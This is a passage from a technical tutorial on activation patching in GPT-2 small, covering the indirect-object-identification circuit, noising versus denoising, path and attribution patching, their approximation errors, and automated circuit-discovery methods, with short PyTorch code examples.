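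The MLP layers hardly matter, except for MLP 0, which matters a lot at S2. Nanda's best guess is that MLP 0 acts as an extension of the token embedding in GPT-2 small, so later layers read the identity of the word at a position from its output. Patching it at S2 would then be much like changing the word itself. Nanda calls the evidence for this only suggestive, but the guess would explain why MLP 0 matters here without being specific to IOI.

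The other MLPs are also necessary as a group. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still does well at the task after they knock out any one MLP other than the first, but fails completely if they knock out all the later ones together. A sweep changes one location at a time, so it can't detect this joint dependence.

### Early, middle and late heads

Patching the output of each head at all positions narrows the effect down to a few heads. The notebook then patches values and attention patterns separately, to tell what each head moves from where it looks:

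| Group | Main heads | Where the output matters | Patching values | Patching the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | L3H0, L5H5, L6H9 | S2 | little effect | large effect |
| Middle | L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | final token | large effect | little effect |
| Late | L9H9, L10H7, L11H10 | final token | little effect | large effect |

For each head, the value score and the pattern score add up to roughly the output score. The heatmap of value scores is hard to read, and the split only becomes obvious in a scatter plot of value scores against output scores. The notebook's summary also includes L7H3 in the middle group.

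The likely explanation is that early heads detect at S2 that the name has occurred before, middle heads move that information to the final token, and late heads use it to decide which name to copy. Attention patterns on the first prompt support this. The middle heads attend from the final token to S2, and the late heads attend from the final token to the indirect object.

The choice of prompts also explains much of the table. Early and late heads mostly attend to tokens in the first clause, where the values are identical in both runs, so patching those values can't change anything, however important they are. The late heads copy the name "Mary" from the first clause, but "Mary" is there in both runs, and only their attention to it differs. Middle heads attend to S2 in both runs, so their attention patterns barely change, but the values at S2 do.

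The keys in the first clause are also identical in both runs, so by the same reasoning, the pattern effects in the early and late heads should come almost entirely from their queries. The notebook doesn't test this prediction, but the module can, using `get_act_patch_attn_head_q_all_pos` and `get_act_patch_attn_head_k_all_pos`.

L3H0 attends from S2 to S1, as expected of a head that detects duplicates, but L5H5 and L6H9 attend from S2 to the token after S1, as induction heads do. Induction heads continue repeated text by finding an earlier copy of the current token and looking at what came next. To test whether L5H5 and L6H9 are induction heads, the notebook runs the model on 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again, and measures how much each head attends from a token's second copy to the token after its first copy. Both turn out to be induction heads. (One line of the notebook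 mistakenly calls L5H5 "L5H0".) Nanda guesses that the model already had these heads for continuing repeated text and reused them to detect duplicates.

### Comparison with the published circuit

The sweeps recover the three broad stages of the circuit. The early heads they find are duplicate token and induction heads, the middle heads are all four S-inhibition heads, and the late heads are one name mover, L9H9, and both negative name movers. That makes ten of the 26 heads in the circuit. Direct logit attribution adds another name mover, L9H6. It also shows that the negative name movers have a strong effect. L10H7 alone makes the wrong name about seven times more likely relative to the right one.

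Most of the missing heads are minor, but two whole classes are missing. Previous token heads act on the token after S1, which comes before the prompts diverge. Their outputs there are the same in both runs, so no sweep with these prompts could detect what the heads do there. Finding them requires corrupted prompts that change the first clause, such as the sentences with three unrelated names that Wang and colleagues used.

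The sweeps also don't show what information the early heads pass on. Swapping "John" for "Mary" at S2 changes both which name is the duplicate and where its first copy is, so the sweeps can't separate the effects of name and position. Wang and colleagues tested each separately. When they altered the position information in the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but keeping its position caused less than 8% of that drop. So these heads mostly pass on where the first "John" is, not the name itself.

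The other missing class is the backup name movers, which do little until something removes the ordinary name movers. Wang and colleagues discovered them when they knocked out all three name movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Of the eight heads that then had the most direct influence on the answer, four closely resemble name movers, while others copy both names or even the subject. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that dropout caused this, because randomly disabling parts of a network during training favors redundancy.

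A sweep is unlikely to pick these heads out because it patches one head at a time and leaves the name movers working. The notebook instead finds them by ablating L9H9, setting its output at the final token to zero in the clean run. L9H9 contributes 2.99 to the logit difference directly, so removing it should reduce the total from 3.55 to about 0.57, but the total only falls to 2.92. L10H7 becomes less negative, which adds about 1, and the backup head L10H10 adds about 0.8, with smaller changes elsewhere. Rescaling by the final LayerNorm explains little of this, since it changes every head's contribution by only about 4%.

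The published circuit is also an imperfect reference. When Wang and colleagues knocked out everything outside it, the remaining heads kept 87% of the model's logit difference. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, with a gap of up to 3.09. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers came within about 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, so a user who checked only whether the recovered heads could do the task would have no reason to suspect that the backup heads existed.

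## What a patching sweep can show, and what it costs

### Denoising and noising

The module's argument names, `corrupted_tokens` and `clean_cache`, assume denoising, the direction used so far, in which clean activations go into a corrupted run. Noising is the reverse. The module has no setting for it, but swapping the two inputs does the job:

```python
with torch.no_grad():
    _, corrupted_cache = model.run_with_cache(corrupted_tokens)
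    noised = patching.get_act_patch_attn_head_out_all_pos(
        model, clean_tokens, corrupted_cache, metric)
```

On the scaled metric from the previous section, a noising patch scores 1 if it has no effect and 0 if it switches the model completely to the corrupted answer.

Heimersheim and Nanda treat denoising as a test of whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it. Their simplest example has two heads, A and B, that feed a later component C, and only C affects the output. C needs the clean signal from both heads in the AND case, but from only one in the OR case.

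| Case | Denoising finds | Noising finds |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | C | A, B, C |
| C = A OR B | A, B, C | C |

In the AND case, denoising A has no effect because B is still corrupted, while noising A is enough to break C. In the OR case, denoising A alone restores C, while noising A has no effect because B is still clean.

The paper also describes a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in layer 0 copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in layer 1 combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising finds the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. Denoising finds only the neuron, because the neuron's clean activation already includes the head's contribution. A high denoising score therefore doesn't mean that a component produces the behavior alone, since earlier components may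 have contributed to its clean activation.

For the IOI batch in the previous section, swapping the clean and corrupted inputs gives no new information. Every prompt is the clean prompt in one pair and the corrupted prompt in another, so both sweeps run the same patches and only the sign of the logit difference changes. Each noising score is therefore one minus the corresponding denoising score. To learn more from noising, the user needs a different kind of corrupted prompt, such as "John and Mary … Charlie", where no name occurs twice.

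### What single patches miss

The backup name movers are an example of an OR case, so an ordinary name mover looks less important under noising than it is, but it usually still shows up in the results. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which later components made up for about 70% of a damaged component's effect, leaving about 30% for a sweep to detect. Patching all the redundant heads together avoids this problem, but the module attaches only one hook per forward pass, so users have to write that experiment themselves.

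Sweeps also can't trace direct connections between components. Wang and colleagues found such connections with path patching. Suppose head A and a later head B both matter. A might affect the output only through B, or it might do so directly while B reads A's signal and amplifies it. A sweep can give the same results in both cases.

Path patching can tell them apart. Because the residual stream is a sum, the experimenter can subtract A's corrupted output from B's input and add A's clean output, without changing what any other component receives. Edge patching does this for each direct connection in the model. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) credits Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues with extending the method to any number of paths. The module has no function for edge or path patching. Exact edge patching needs a separate forward pass for each edge, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) puts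 the number of edges in GPT-2 small at around 10,000. A sweep over heads needs 144 passes.

As with the IOI scores, a patch in any denoising experiment may only damage the wrong answer. Nanda found a likely case in the landmark prompts. "Eiffel Tower" splits into " E", "iff", "el" and " Tower", and "Colosseum" into " Co", "los", "se" and "um". Patching the residual stream at either the third or the fourth token raises the score of "Paris" relative to "Rome". Nanda speculates that the model recognises the Colosseum at "se" but the Eiffel Tower only at " Tower". If so, the patch at the third token mostly destroys information about the Colosseum, and only the patch at the fourth adds information about the Eiffel Tower.

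Looking at the two answers separately helps here. The module keeps one number per patch, but a metric is an ordinary Python function and can save others as it runs:

```python
answer_logits = []

def metric_with_log(logits):
    pair = logits[:, -1].gather(-1, answer_tokens)
    answer_logits.append(pair.mean(0).tolist())  # [right, wrong]
    return metric(logits)
```

If the right answer's logit hasn't risen, the patch probably only did damage. Probabilities are less useful for this check, because lowering the wrong answer's logit raises the probability of every other token. *Test, then Route* (2026) handles the problem by counting a patch as changing the answer only if the two candidate answers together still have at least 30% of the probability.

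### Noise, swapped names and metrics

The choice of corruption and metric can change which heads a sweep finds. Zhang and Nanda tested this on IOI by patching the output of every head in GPT-2 small at all positions, averaged over 500 prompts. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. They corrupted S2 either by replacing it with the other name or by adding Gaussian noise to its embedding, as the ROME paper did. The table gives the number of heads they detected in four of the circuit's classes:

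| Corruption | Metric | Name movers (of 3) | S-inhibition (of 4) | Negative name movers (of 2) | Induction (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped name | Probability | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise | Probability | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Swapped name | Logit difference | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

All the detected heads belong to the published circuit, but every combination misses much of it. Noise also made one head, L0H10, appear to hurt performance under the probability metric, although it is a duplicate token head that normally helps. Its attention from S2 to S1 mostly disappeared when S2's embedding was noisy.

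Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model in a state unlike any that occurred in training, and the name movers' attention gives some support for this. On clean prompts, these heads put 58% of their attention on the indirect object. Swapping the names just reverses which name they attend to, but noise splits their attention, with 26% on the indirect object and 21% on S1. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' values then brings the scaled logit difference back to 1.04 with swapped names, but only to 0.49 with noise.

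The corruption method also matters for factual recall. On 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, adding noise gave a clear peak in the effect of the MLP layers around layer 16. The peak was hardly visible with swapped subjects, and across settings it was two to five times higher with noise. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, however, swapping the numbers gave the sharper peak.

Part of the peak also comes from patching several neighbouring layers at once, as the ROME paper did. When the prompt was corrupted with noise and the effect was measured as a probability, patching the layers together gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. The module patches one layer at a time, so an attempt to reproduce the ROME result with `get_act_patch_mlp_out` will probably give a much weaker peak.

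Probability can miss heads that lower the correct answer's score, because it can't go below zero. After a name swap, GPT-2 small gives the original indirect object a probability of 0.03, so no patch can lower it by more than 0.03. Patching the negative name mover L11H10 lowered it by 0.022, just short of the 0.027 cutoff. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the starting probability was 0.0005, and they found both negative name movers with logit difference but neither with probability.

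"Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models" recommends swapping tokens rather than adding noise whenever a suitable replacement exists, and measuring logit difference rather than probability. Logit difference also cancels out the effect of heads that raise every name's score equally, since these heads don't help the model choose between the names. The experiments cover only denoising, in models of up to 6 billion parameters, but the argument that probability can't fall below zero applies to any model.

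They also recommend corrupting different tokens in turn. When they replaced the two names in the first clause and left S2 alone, they found all three name movers and both negative name movers using logit difference, but no S-inhibition heads. Running one sweep that changes S2 and another that changes the first clause therefore recovers more of the circuit than either sweep alone.

### Beyond the prompt template

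However carefully the user chooses the prompts, a sweep describes the model's behaviour on those prompts only. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the IOI circuit itself on sentences that repeat both names, like those that Wang and colleagues used to trip up the model. The simple rule of discarding the repeated name gives no answer there. The team used 200 prompts of each kind and compared the full model with the circuit alone:

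| Mentions of the indirect object | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 |

On the new sentences, the circuit does better than the model it is supposed to explain, because researchers test a circuit by replacing everything outside it with average activations. In the IOI circuit, S2 is the only token with a route through the duplicate token and induction heads. The test therefore removes the signal that "Mary" also occurs twice and leaves the signal about "John", which happens to point to the right answer. In the full model, S-inhibition head L8H6 splits its attention between the second "Mary" and S2.

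When the team searched for new circuits on the longer sentences, they found all the original heads again. The connections overlapped by 92% for two mentions and 85% for three. So the heads generalise well, but the simple rule doesn't describe what they do. Someone who had run sweeps only on the original template could not have noticed that the rule was wrong.

A head can also have functions unrelated to the task. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool built at Anthropic for viewing attention heads across a broad sample of text, and applies it to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. One head, already known to help measure the width of a line of text, also connects the pieces of long words and the two tokens of years such as 1776. Another head, known for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions, had no such questions among its strongest examples. It seems to help the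 model repeat relevant content from earlier in the text, and choosing an answer is one case of that.

Luger and colleagues conclude that a head's behaviour on broad text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. They chose a handful of heads as case studies, so "rarely" is a judgement rather than a measured rate, but their conclusion is a good reason to be careful with labels like "name mover". An easy check is to predict what the head should do on very different text and see whether it does, as in the notebook's test of induction heads on repeated random tokens.

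### Attribution patching

All these checks need more forward passes. Attribution patching, which Nanda developed with colleagues while at Anthropic, estimates all the patches at once. Let m(a) be the metric on the corrupted prompt as a function of one activation a. An exact patch measures:

effect = m(a_clean) − m(a_corrupted)

If the change in a is small, m is close to a straight line between the two values, and a first-order Taylor expansion gives:

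m(a_clean) ≈ m(a_corrupted) + (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∇m(a_corrupted)

effect ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∇m(a_corrupted)

The gradient ∇m is the slope of the metric with respect to each element of the activation. One backward pass computes it for every activation in the model. For the outputs of all heads in the IOI example, the code is short:

```python
acts = {}

def keep(act, hook):
    act.retain_grad()
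    acts[hook.name] = act
    return act

names = [get_act_name("z", layer) for layer in range(model.cfg.n_layers)]
logits = model.run_with_hooks(
    corrupted_tokens, fwd_hooks=[(name, keep) for name in names])
metric(logits).backward()

estimates = torch.stack([
    ((clean_cache[name] - acts[name]) * acts[name].grad).sum(dim=(0, 1, 3))
    for name in names
]).detach()
```

The result has one row per layer and one column per head, like the output of `get_act_patch_attn_head_out_all_pos`. This code can't run inside `torch.no_grad()` because it needs gradients.

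Nanda estimates how much compute attribution patching saves on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 25 heads. Activation patching every head at each of 100 positions takes 48 × 25 × 100 = 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes one forward pass on the clean input, one on the corrupted input, and a backward pass. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes, or 30,000 times less compute. Nanda acknowledges that this comparison is somewhat unfair, because a sensible user would first patch each head at all positions together, which takes 1,200 passes and reduces the saving to 300-fold.

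### Where the approximation fails

In Nanda's tests on IOI, the estimates were accurate for head outputs, queries, keys, values, attention patterns and most whole layers, but inaccurate for the residual stream and MLP 0. Patching one head changes the residual stream only slightly, but patching the stream itself replaces everything at that position, and a linear approximation is inaccurate for such a large change.

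LayerNorm makes this worse. It rescales the residual stream to a fixed length, so changing the vector's length doesn't affect the output, and the gradient in that direction is zero. A small patch is usually almost perpendicular to the residual stream, so its estimate loses little accuracy. The estimate for a patch to the whole stream can lose a lot, even near the last layer, where Nanda had expected the estimates to be almost perfect.

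Saturation also causes errors. If an attention weight is close to 0 in the corrupted run and the patch would raise it to nearly 1, the slope at the starting point is almost zero, so the estimate is close to zero even though the exact effect may be large. Missing an important component is a more serious error than overrating an unimportant one, because the user can check a short list of high scores with exact patches but will probably never check the low ones.

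Zhang and Wang (*When Attribution Patching Lies*, 2026) used TransformerLens to measure the errors in attribution patching's estimates. For each model and task, they took the five components with the largest exact effects and divided the average error of the estimates by the range of the exact effects. The resulting error was 18% for IOI in GPT-2 and 20% for IOI in Llama-3.1-8B, but 53% for factual recall in Llama. In GPT-2, head L4H11 ranked 7th on IOI by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, so a user who checked only the top 20 estimates would have missed it.

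Zhang and Wang reduce the error by adding the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, which accounts for the curvature of m. Splitting the correction into five steps cut the error on GPT-2's IOI task from 18% to 3%. On factual recall in Llama, one of the hardest cases, the error fell only from 53% to 49%.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, instead run exact patches on a small sample of components and use the typical error in that sample to adjust the estimates for the rest. For a single prompt, this lowered the average error by up to 26% compared with using the same compute for exact patches of the largest estimates. The module can run the exact patches for either approach, since `index_df` accepts any list of heads.

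### Finding whole circuits

Gradients save even more computation on edges, because there are so many edges. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) introduced edge attribution patching, which multiplies the change in one component's output by the gradient at another component's input. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) explains that later variants average the gradient over several points between the two activations. This helps when the gradient at one end is misleading.

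*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compares ways of finding circuits on four tasks. It scores each method by how well its circuits reproduce the full model's behaviour, at sizes from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. Attribution methods and methods that train a mask to select the important parts did best.

A user who wants to know how much one head matters should still patch it rather than rely on gradients. Zhang and Wang tested GIM, a gradient method designed for this kind of circuit score, and its estimates for individual heads were worse than those from plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks.

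Many automatic methods also add up an edge's scores over all token positions, so an edge that scores +100 at one position and −100 at another looks unimportant. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) measured this cancellation on IOI in GPT-2 small. Preventing it changed 17% of the edges in the top 1%, compared with 4% when they only changed the sample of prompts. Their method scores positions separately, and on a task about completing years it matched the older circuits' performance with far fewer edges. Similarly, a head that helps at one position and hurts at another can show little overall effect with the module's `all_pos` functions, but the `by_pos` functions avoid this by patching each position separately.

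Haklay and colleagues also deal with prompts of different lengths, which the module can't align. They label spans of text by role, so "war" in one prompt corresponds to "Black Plague" in another. Their published code is a better starting point than the module for position-specific edges or prompts that don't fit one template.

The library `nnsight` can run interventions on remote servers for models too large for the user's own hardware. Another library, `pyvene`, suits experiments that patch several places at once or train the intervention itself. HeadVis has an open-source interface for seeing what a head does on ordinary text, though users must build the part that connects it to their own model.
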